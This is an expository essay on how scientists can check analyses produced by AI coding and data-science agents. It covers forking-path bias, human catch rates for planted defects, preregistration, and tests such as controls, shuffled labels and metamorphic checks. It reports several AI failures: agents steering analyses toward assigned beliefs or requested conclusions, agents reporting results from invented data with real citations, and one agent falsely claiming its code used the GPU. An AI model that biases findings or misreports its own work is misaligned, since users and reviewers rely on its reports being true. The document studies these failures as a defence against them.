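The same problem arises when scientists use a language model to label texts and then analyse the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that researchers could make almost any hypothesis look significant by deliberately choosing the model and prompt, even if they chose only among the best-performing models.

### Uneven scrutiny

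A user who checks surprising results more carefully than expected ones can bias findings, even without asking for a particular result. Suppose an agent's analyses contain 100 errors, 50 that push results in the direction the user expects and 50 that push them the other way. If the user catches 20% of the errors behind expected results and 80% of those behind surprising results, 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second remain. The remaining errors favour the expected direction four to one, even though every correction the user made was right. Catching half of each kind would also leave 50 errors, but with 25 in each direction.

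The percentages are invented, but the habit is easy to fall into when a check takes one more message. Suppose a misplaced baseline gives a materials scientist a fitted peak height of 0.7. She would probably question the result if she had expected 1, but if she had expected 0.7, she might never discover the error.

AI agents can also scrutinise results unevenly. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. The two sides got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them grew with each round and widened again when the agents chose what to report.

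The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents found nearly the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence for its position. The one with pro-immigration views wrote that the analysis "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and switched to a different model. Both responses are defensible, so reviewers had little to object to. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the final analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined.

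Newer models seem less easily swayed by an assigned belief. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the immigration result with Sonnet 4.6, but with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant effect that matched its assigned belief. However, Luna found a false positive in 98% of the simulated trials when asked for a finding.

Bias can also enter after the numbers are final. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same immigration question, 20 times each. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in two runs and Codex in three. When the prompt instructed them to select the results that "most closely align with the hypothesis", Claude Code's count rose to 18, while Codex's rose only to five.

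Claude Code's estimates hardly changed between the prompts. The share that significantly favoured the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agent did change how it drew conclusions from the estimates. Under the neutral prompt, ten of its conclusions cited a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six outcomes to be significant, while only two did under the other prompt. Anyone who relies on outcome review should therefore look at the full table of estimates before reading the summary.

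### How much agents disagree about the same data

Agents reach different answers even when nobody presses them. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6) the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade. But a user who sees only one answer may not realise that the agent chose how to measure volume.

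One of the more obscure choices was whether to keep the sign of autocorrelation, a measure of market efficiency that describes how far each price change predicts the next. The typical trend was +1.6% a year among agents that ignored the sign and −0.6% among those that kept it. For four of the six questions, the middle half of the agents' estimates spanned more than three times the standard error that a typical agent reported. The error bars on a single agent's plot therefore left out most of the uncertainty.

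As in the Moorfields eye study, runs of the same model tended to make similar choices. All the Opus agents measured market efficiency with one method, and 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. A round of written AI peer review left the spread in results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports shrank the spread by 80% to 99% among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. Most agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to shares, while most that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

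### Preregistration

Preregistration means filing a dated analysis plan before seeing the results. If the plan names one test and the agent runs that test, the false-positive rate stays at 5%, however many other analyses were possible.

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. With an existing dataset, a user can let an agent search for an hour, then register the analysis that gave the preferred result as if it had been planned from the start. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises the same objection for studies that use a language model as their measuring instrument, because anyone can run a released model repeatedly before registering. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet.

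Plans also need more detail than agents tend to give them. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, none of the 20 plans that Codex wrote under the neutral prompt specified what result would count as support. Claude Code ran on average 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied. An agent may also depart from its plan, as one did in the Moorfields eye study when it adjusted for injections. A useful plan therefore specifies the main test and how its result will be judged, and someone has to compare the final analysis with the plan.

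Preregistration also has a drawback, since it rules out much of the exploration that makes agents attractive. Scientists can still explore if they label the results as exploratory and test them on new data.

### Logging every analysis

Software can record everything an agent runs, which is much harder with a human analyst. The record matters because authors who hand work over to an agent may not know what it did or chose not to do, as the political scientist Pepinsky warns in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*.

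But it is hard to use a log of an agent's analyses to correct a p-value fairly. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 analyses and adjusted its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the data and ran Sol 200 more times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252, so the size of the correction depends on how long the agent happened to search. The log also leaves out other people's attempts and analyses the agent would have tried if the data had looked different. Brookings' *The train has left the station* warns of "collective p-hacking" if hundreds of researchers set agents to work on one dataset.

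Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent instead. Their method repeats the original prompt on random subsets of the data and records how often the agent picks the same analysis again. The corrected p-value is

*p*(corrected) = *λ* × *p*

where *λ* is the chance of picking the analysis when its p-value is at least as low as the original, divided by the chance of picking it overall. For Luna's minimum-wage analysis *λ* was 1.72, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials, the correction cut Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%.

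The method needed 640 reruns per analysis to achieve that result, and it misses more real effects than a test planned in advance. With 240 reruns, it detected a moderate effect on employment 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the planned test. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without seeing any results. In a conversation-first system, users keep asking for changes after looking at the plots, and the method can't correct for those choices.

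### Reporting all reasonable analyses

Researchers can also run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao had agents do this for ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, a second rejected invalid ones before anyone saw an estimate, a third ran the combinations and a fourth reviewed the code. This cost between $28 and $96 per paper.

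Across 1,755 analyses, the direction of an effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. For two papers, no analysis supported the published conclusion at the 5% level. For another paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative, so believing the result depends on accepting the published definition.

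The percentages count every analysis equally, including near-duplicates, so they are not probabilities that a conclusion is true. The best analysis may be in the minority. The percentages also depend on who lists the analyses. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) ran each paper once with a single AI auditor rating the choices, so it could not measure how much another run would have changed the outcome. Agents may also overlook whole approaches. All 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's trading experiment fitted a straight-line trend. None tried relative changes, which 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the instructions may explain part of that gap, and Bertran and colleagues recommend that scientists publish their prompts along with the code and data.

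## How often people notice errors in agents' work

Silent errors and selective analyses do lasting harm only if nobody notices them before other people rely on the result. Conversation-first systems leave it mostly to the user to notice them. Researchers can measure how well users do this by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many people find them. In most such experiments, people missed more errors than they found, and they were often confident about the work they accepted.

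### An experiment with planted defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers set the agent's first attempt to be correct in two tasks, contain a silent defect in two and fail visibly in two. Because they planted the defects themselves, the results describe the participants rather than a particular model.

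Participants could read, edit and run the code and ask the agent questions. They had to get the code through automated checks before moving on, and the instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality. The checks missed silent defects. When they caught a visible failure, participants got a comment describing what was wrong.

In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it silently ignored the refunds. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect. In another, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it used ≤ instead of <, so it also merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 people fixed this defect. The Moorfields cohort lost 184 eyes to the same kind of error.

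Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, or 39% across both. If 10% of an agent's scripts contained a silent error and users fixed 39% of those errors, about 6% of the scripts would still be wrong.

The first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary use. Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done, and one participant said afterwards that this feedback had made them suspect a trap. Scientists rarely get such feedback. However, another participant put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and a scientist with a paper at stake might try harder.

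### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as rereading the requirements, running the code on their own examples or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix defects.

Participants' confidence in a solution was a poor guide to whether they had caught its defects. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, and it hardly changed after they had seen their first-round results.

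The researchers also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and this rating was more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. The rating was informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A user may therefore learn more by asking "did I check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "am I sure?"

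Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defect. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect (62% against 43%), which is consistent with pausing to read or think.

Participants went beyond the required automated checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but many of their extra checks could not have exposed the defect.

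| How the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested particular requirements, but not in a way that exposed the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The billing task shows why a general check is weak. Rerunning the supplied example can't reveal an error with refunds if the example has no refunds, and a test with a cancelled charge would also pass. If a member has one charge and an equal refund, the total should be zero, but the faulty code gives the full charge. Anyone who understands billing can make this check without reading the code, though it is hard to think of.

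Participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks in the second round, up from 31% in the first, even though they did extra checking about as often (91% of tasks, compared with 92%). Most of the improvement seems to come from better-aimed checks, although the increase in such checks, taken alone, could be due to chance.

### Programming skill and visible failures

Beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects (two of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1% (eight of 14). The trend is plausible, but only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident.

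People who often delegated long tasks to AI were not detectably more thorough or more successful than people who rarely did. Using agents a lot may not teach people where agents go wrong, since a user who misses a silent error usually gets no correction.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. In their preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants caught 38.9% of silent defects before they saw a visible failure and 40% after, so there was no overall effect.

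But the timing of the defect may matter. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants caught 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they caught one of 11 (9.1%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Still, the second figure comes from six people, and two more catches would have tripled it. The researchers call the result suggestive.

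Decades of research describe automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely the longer it works well. Consistent with this, one interviewee said they examined the AI's work at first, then handed the work over to it once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others mentioned approving commands without examining them. If visible failures keep people alert even briefly, agents that repair their own crashes remove a useful reminder to check their work.

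### People who cannot read the code

Everyone in that experiment knew some Python, and the tasks were short and unrelated to science, so we can't infer from the catch rates how often a biologist who has never programmed would notice errors in a fitted curve. She would have fewer ways to check the curve, but she might also have strong expectations about it, which the participants couldn't have had about an invented list of gym classes.

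*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) describes a test closer to her situation. Its ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from a fictional television company. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that was already dated by then, wrote the code and a plain-language account of its methods and results. Participants saw only the account. The researchers had corrected these accounts by hand to match the code, but real users cannot count on such a match.

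To make participants careful, Virk and Liu warned them on every task that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its methods in their own words, and offered the best three a $6 bonus on top of $8 pay. Even so, participants found no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. When the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200, it tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored the season, although people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

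Missing steps were harder to spot than wrong ones. Nobody named the variables that the AI should have added to its sales model. Similarly, no agent in the fisheries test added the collinearity check that was missing from its instructions.

Some of the flaws are open to dispute. All ten participants accepted a plan that kept advertising and other spending within its past range, which Virk and Liu count as a failure of critical thinking. A statistician might defend that limit, because a model's predictions are less reliable outside the range of its data. The study gave people text and summary numbers but no charts, and several participants asked for something more concrete. It therefore tested how people read an agent's explanation, which is only one part of outcome review.

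In a second survey with 18 people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into clearly marked steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When the researchers added two alternative methods to each step, only four of nine people noticed, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. On half of the tasks, though, people found the most flaws when they saw the alternatives. With nine people per version, these differences are at most suggestive.

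Quick checks of the data had mixed results in two studies of analysts that O'Brien (2025) summarises in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*. Gu and colleagues found that glancing at a table's shape and column names worked well for validating AI-written analyses, and that more experienced analysts also formed expectations about the data and tested them. In the study by Ragavan and colleagues, a user accepted a summary table because it had the right shape, though its numbers were wrong. A glance at the shape would reveal that the DS-STAR table had 25 rows instead of five, but not that the figure for a fishery's catch was 18% too low.

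Users may also ignore the warnings that they are best placed to judge. *MUSE* (2026) tested people who worked with data-science agents. In two versions of the set-up, software flagged likely mistakes, and participants succeeded in 90% of tasks, compared with 50% in a third version. The agents' most common mistake, at 56%, was to assume without checking what the tables and columns contained. Yet participants rarely responded to warnings about the meaning of the data, revising the work after two of them and asking about one. A scientist who collected the data and read such a warning would know at once whether a column holds visit dates or diagnosis dates.

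### When the agent's account is reassuring

Most agents offer a log or summary of the steps they took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading it helps users notice errors. Its three studies had 12 people each and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that searches websites and can run code. None of the tasks was a scientific analysis, but, like scientists checking an agent's results, the users had to judge answers they hadn't worked out themselves.

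In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

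The second study used answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had already produced. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays came with different questions, so part of the gap may reflect differences in the questions' difficulty. People who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent looked for a child's ticket price, a sensible step, without showing that it failed to find one.

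Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the existing one. Participants using the new interface found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent's answer, by 0.85 standard deviations, than with the existing interface. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest a risk that a clearer display can make users more confident without improving their accuracy.

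### Reviewers of finished papers

Reviewers who have the code can still miss errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which reviewers had one hour with an agent-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers had altered the paper so that parts of it misrepresented the code or the agent's logs. Four reviewers who received the paper and the code reported a total of 21 problems, only one of which matched a planted error. Another four, who could also question an AI auditor with access to the full research record, reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors.

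Some of the other 20 problems that the first group reported may be real, because there may be errors besides the planted ones. Eight people are too few to show how much the auditor helps, and the team that built the auditor also ran the test. The first group's result is still sobering, because journals that require authors to share code give reviewers much the same material as that group had, usually with no more time to use it.

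Reviewers already missed most errors in papers before agents wrote them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes three trials in which errors were planted in manuscripts. In one, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found an average of two of eight weaknesses. In another, 203 reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine errors, and short training helped only a little. Users of agents can't fairly be held to a standard that expert reviewers of human work haven't met. But at least the author of a conventional paper knew how the analysis was done, while with an agent's paper, possibly no person does.

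### How people decide what to inspect

O'Brien surveyed 199 scientists at the University of Michigan in May 2024 and interviewed 14. They most often reported checking generated code by running it and looking at the output, as in the larger survey a year later. Some asked the model to explain its code and took the explanation as confirmation, without consulting the documentation. The scientists were typically confident that they would catch errors, but their session logs contained several unintended changes that could have affected their science. The study took place before agents were common, and most of the scientists were using chatbots.

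Professional developers also take shortcuts when checking agents' code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. These developers oversee some of the work early, by setting rules for the agent, planning with it and watching it work. Afterwards, when they find the code hard to review, some treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. This is reasonable if the tests are independent of the code, but much less so if the agent wrote both, because the tests can then contain the same error as the code, as Hamdi and colleagues found.

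Others check the result first and look further only if it seems wrong. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study worked this way, and one of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees admitted to looking at little of the agent's work "unless it is not working." This is a sensible way to save time, but it catches only errors that cause an obvious failure or make the result look wrong.

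### An expert who missed the error

The astrophysicist Paul Sutter describes such a failure in *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (Nautilus, 2026). More than a decade ago he built VIDE, a program that finds voids, the large empty regions between galaxies. Over several weeks, coding agents rewrote its core, drew the plots and drafted the commentary. The new version was ten times faster and could handle surveys a hundred times larger.

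In February 2026, Sutter presented the work to his collaborators. About ten minutes in, one of them asked about the new way of handling the edges of a survey. A survey covers only part of the sky, so a program that looks for empty space needs a rule for where the data stop. Sutter answered easily, but when the collaborator asked again and pointed, he saw that the edge handling was wrong, along with everything the program had calculated from it. He calls the mistake subtle but does not say what it was.

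Sutter had written the original program and had been coding since childhood, so he knew both programming and the field. Unlike the non-programmer, he could have found the error himself, but nothing prompted him to look. He had checked the agents' reasoning, they "never once hesitated", and he felt no doubt in all those weeks. He thinks a couple of hours of proper testing would have revealed the problem.

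The person who did find it knew the subject and had not spent weeks with the agent. The same combination helped in a case that the computer scientist Greg Durrett describes in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026). In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew and quickly saw that the AI had made mistakes. One supposed error depended on a calibration method that specialists generally avoid using alone.

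Both stories suggest that a knowledgeable colleague is a good safeguard, but they can't show how often such a colleague catches an error, because the errors people write about are ones that someone caught. For example, there would have been no article if Sutter's collaborator had missed the problem too.

### Whether delegation erodes the ability to check

Lisanne Bainbridge warned in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation," cited by Dissanayake and colleagues, that people who supervise machines instead of doing routine work themselves lose the practice they need to step in when the machines fail. Scientists who stop writing analysis code may likewise gradually become worse at judging it.

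One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." A participant in the main experiment said that AI may help users finish a piece of work without helping them learn from it. These are impressions, and people may overestimate or underestimate their own skills. The experiment offers only indirect evidence. Better programmers caught more silent defects, so a loss of skill would probably mean more missed errors. Frequent users of agents did no worse than others, which is some evidence against a rapid decline, but a single session cannot rule out that they started out as better programmers. A proper test would follow the same people for months or years and measure how well they find errors without help.

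Sutter denies that AI took any ability from him. His account partly supports this, because he recognised the mistake as soon as his colleague pointed to it. He had instead fallen out of the habit of testing, and he has since gone back to testing everything the agents produce.

Beginners risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. O'Brien summarises observational studies by Prather and colleagues in which students who struggled with programming tended to overestimate how much of the generated code was correct. Whether or not AI caused their difficulties, these students were the least inclined to check the code, even though they most needed to.

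For users of conversation-first systems, knowing the method may matter more than knowing Python. To find the misplaced baseline, the scientist with the absorption spectrum needs to know that someone has to choose where the baseline begins and ends, and that a bad choice shrinks the peak, but she doesn't need to know how to write a fitting routine. People have usually learned such things by making the choice themselves and seeing it go wrong. A student whose agent has always chosen the baseline may not know to ask about it.

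## Tests of the results that need no code reading

Scientists relied on software they couldn't read long before AI agents existed. The program that turns a spectrometer's raw signal into a spectrum usually comes from the instrument's maker, who rarely publishes the source code. Scientists trust the program because it gives the right answer for reference samples and its results fit with other things they know. A defender of outcome review can argue that an agent's script should be judged the same way.

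In Seascapemodels' *Do AI coding agents save scientists time?*, an ecologist wants to understand analysis code line by line before using it, but makes exceptions for unusual figures, which can be checked by eye, and interactive apps, which can be checked by using them. The exception for figures covers whether the layout, axes and colours are right, but not whether the plotted numbers are.

The comparison with vendor software is limited because an agent may write a new script for each request, and only one person may ever use it. Many laboratories run the same release of a vendor's program, so one of them has probably already reported any serious error. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and Stocken, 2023) similarly describes the statistical programs in clinical trials as "one-off" because each is written for a specific dataset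 from a single study. The user of a one-off script has to do the testing that other customers do for vendor software.

Much of that testing requires no code reading, and some of it finds errors that code reading can't. For example, if someone swapped two tubes in the laboratory, the results can be wrong even if every line of the script is correct.

An invented example shows how the tests work. A biologist has blood samples from 12 donors, six of whom took a drug. RNA sequencing has counted the RNA fragments from each of 20,000 genes in each sample, and a gene's count indicates how active it was. She asks an agent which genes the drug affects. The agent returns a table with a p-value and a log2 fold change for each gene (1 means activity doubled, −1 means it halved). It also returns a volcano plot, which shows the two values against each other.

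### Controls and planted effects

A control is a measurement whose result the user can predict. A positive control should show an effect and a negative control should not. Tang (2026), in *4 tests before you trust vibe-coded results*, suggests using genes whose activity differs between the sexes. In samples from women, the gene XIST should be very active, while RPS4Y1 and DDX3Y, which lie on the Y chromosome, should show almost no activity. If the pattern is reversed, the sample labels are probably wrong.

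Tang once caught an error in a similar way. Claude Code had written a script to highlight particular genes in a volcano plot. The script ran without errors, but one of its gene identifiers was for the wrong gene. Tang noticed because a gene that should have been much more active was not where he expected it on the plot.

The sex genes would reveal a swap between a man's sample and a woman's, but not between samples from a treated and an untreated woman. To detect the second kind of swap, the biologist needs a gene that the drug reliably affected in earlier studies. Controls are also poor at detecting errors of size. If the script made every fold change 10% too small, XIST would still look normal.

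The user should look up the controls in the table of numbers, because an agent can get them right from memory. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested agents on 18 multiple-choice questions about datasets of gene activity in single cells. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 averaged 95% correct with the data and 83% without any data. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left".

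When Zhang and Li edited the data to support a different answer, the Claude agents followed the data in only 61% of runs. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data conflicted with known biology, though a scientist might also distrust such data. On the ten questions about particular genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless codes raised the share of runs that followed the edited data from 58% to 93%. A biologist can also replace gene names with codes before an analysis and restore them afterward.

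A known-answer test runs the script on data for which the right result is known. Here, the data could be a simulated table of 12 samples with realistic random variation, in which 200 chosen genes are twice as active in the treated samples. The script should find most of the 200, with log2 fold changes near 1, and few other genes. This test can expose a wrong formula or a reversed comparison, but not errors in reading the real file or errors that arise only with complications the simulation lacks, such as missing values. A simulation written by the same agent can also contain the same errors as the script, as the agents' tests did in some of Hamdi and colleagues' failed runs.

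Known-answer tests can miss many faults if the test cases are random. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The task is largely geometry and comes from a 1986 experiment. The agents used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the 52 programs that ran, four failed a test of 200 random inputs with known answers. Another 21 passed it but gave at least one wrong answer on a million further inputs. The first test caught four of the 25 programs with known faults.

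Most of the faults that the 200 random test inputs missed were rare. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in a test of that size. But a single well-chosen input could have exposed the most common fault. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions used the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For three points nearly in a line, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1 and the circle through the points has a radius of about 5. A faulty version would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2. Someone who knows the subject can think of such cases, which is why *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) recommends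 testing edge cases informed by expertise in the field.

A correct answer does not prove that the agent reached it properly. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents that extract values from datasheets. The experiment counted only runs that passed a check of the final answer, so that check inevitably flagged none of the 50 Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs with a planted fault in the process. The risk is that the same faulty process gives a wrong answer on the next file.

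### Shuffled labels

The biologist can also assign the "treated" labels to six donors at random and rerun the script. Any real effect of the drug should then disappear. On average, about 1,000 of the 20,000 genes will still have p-values below 0.05, but usually none should remain significant after correction for the number of tests. A single shuffle can be misleading because many genes rise and fall together, so she should repeat it perhaps 100 times.

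If many genes stay significant in most shuffles, the script is producing effects from noise. One common cause is treating several measurements of the same donor as if they came from different people. To catch this, she has to shuffle the labels of whole donors, because shuffling individual measurements would hide the error.

Shuffling doesn't reveal errors that weaken a real effect or reverse its direction, because the shuffled results show no effect with or without those errors. It also doesn't detect confounding. If the laboratory processed all the treated samples on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday, the apparent drug effect may be a difference between days, and shuffling removes that difference too.

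Rerunning the script on shuffled data also can't show whether the agent searched for an appealing result, because the script may be sound, as GPT-6 Luna's scripts were. To detect such a search, a user has to give a fresh agent the shuffled data and the original request.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, using GPT-5.2-Codex and 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. For each dataset, the agent ran 100 analyses of the real data and 100 of a version with every column shuffled, answering each time on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). On five datasets, it consistently answered yes on the real data and gave clearly different answers on the shuffled data. On another five, it leaned towards no on average. On the last, about student-teacher ratios in schools, its average answer was a weak yes (55.8), but its answers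 overlapped too much with those it gave on the shuffled data.

A user who ran the agent once could have received a yes on any of the 11 datasets. In some runs on pure noise, the agent reported a strong relationship because it misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value. Asking an AI how stable a conclusion is could not replace repeating the analysis, since a supervising agent's estimates on shuffled data had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual spread of answers.

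Most scientists won't run an agent 200 times for one question. Most verdicts on the real data settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets, where a user most needs the test, took far more.

### Counts, units and broken input

Counting rows is the easiest check. The biologist starts with 12 samples and 20,000 genes and should know how many of each remain after every step, and why. This would have exposed the missing eyes in the Moorfields study to anyone who knew how many to expect. But counting can't detect errors that leave the number of rows unchanged. If the script sorts the samples by name but leaves the treatment labels in their old order, there are still 12 samples and 12 labels. Comparing XIST expression with each donor's recorded sex might reveal the mismatch.

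Units need a separate check. A doubling of activity is 1 on the log2 scale but 0.69 in natural logarithms, and a reader who takes 0.69 for a log2 value will think that activity rose by only 62%. She can ask the agent to show one gene's raw counts next to its fold change and calculate the fold change herself. King and colleagues recommend checking intermediate results too. One team they describe, building an index of resilience to wildfire, plotted maps and distributions at every stage and tested how the code handled missing values.

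Another of Tang's tests is to feed the code nonsense, such as an empty file, misspelled gene names or text in place of numbers. Good code stops with an error. If the code returns a tidy table, it has ignored the problem or made something up. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a case of made-up data in an agent system for the Earth sciences. The developers found that the system had published results based on invented lookup tables and climate averages, with high confidence and citations to real datasets. They now require any tool that can't reach its source to report a failure.

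This test works best when the biologist runs the finished script, unchanged, on the broken file. If she asks the agent to analyse the file instead, it may repair the file or rewrite the script without telling her. A proper error message shows only that the script detects bad input, such as an empty file. The script can still use the wrong formula on valid data.

### Changes with a predictable effect

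Sometimes a user doesn't know the right answer but knows how it should change when the input changes. Software engineers call checking for that change metamorphic testing. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 paper that presented it as a new approach.

In the gene example, swapping the labels "treated" and "untreated" should reverse the sign of every fold change and leave the p-values unchanged. Doubling one gene's counts in the treated samples should raise its log2 fold change by about 1; a rise of 0.69 would mean the script uses natural logarithms. Doubling every count in one sample imitates deeper sequencing. The analysis should correct for this, so the results should barely change. None of these tests would show that the script had dropped a donor.

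In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) measured how many errors such tests catch in optimisation models. An optimisation model might find the cheapest mix of trucks and vans for a set of deliveries. The tests check whether a model responds to a change as theory requires. Raising the budget, for example, can never make the best plan worse. Li and Hai planted one error at a time in 326 correct models and ran a set of these tests.

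| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Minimises instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% |
| Reverses a limit ("at least" for "at most") | 73.3% |
| Leaves out part of the cost or profit | 44.2% |
| Leaves out a limit | 42.9% |
| Swaps the values of two limits | 41.4% |
| Attaches a number to the wrong item | 27.1% |
| Doubles the whole cost or profit | 0% |

The tests caught 56.1% of the errors in the first five rows and flagged none of the correct models. They also caught 40.4% of the faulty models that gave the right answer for the original numbers, all of which a known-answer test on those numbers would have missed. The error in the last row leads to the same plan but makes the reported cost wrong.

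Some of the tests relied on a reference description of the correct model, which a user wouldn't have. Without it, the detection rate for missing limits fell from 42.9% to zero. People reading explanations of AI-written analyses also struggled to notice what was missing, so these tests don't make up for that weakness. Biological theory rarely predicts a result as exactly as optimisation theory does, so the biologist has to decide how much movement counts as "hardly", and she will sometimes suspect a correct script.

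### Comparison with an established tool

If a trusted program can do part of the job, its results should agree with the script's. Tang gives the example of an AI-written program for counting cells, which a scientist can check by running ImageJ, a widely used image-analysis tool, on the same images. Our biologist could run her table of counts through an established package such as DESeq2 and plot its fold changes against the script's. Most genes should lie close to the diagonal.

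Such a comparison can also disprove an agent's claims about its own work. The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding* describes a researcher who asked Claude Code to speed up a tool from the brain-imaging package FSL by writing a version that used the computer's graphics processor. Claude said the new version used it, but quick tests showed that the processor was idle and the program was much slower than the original.

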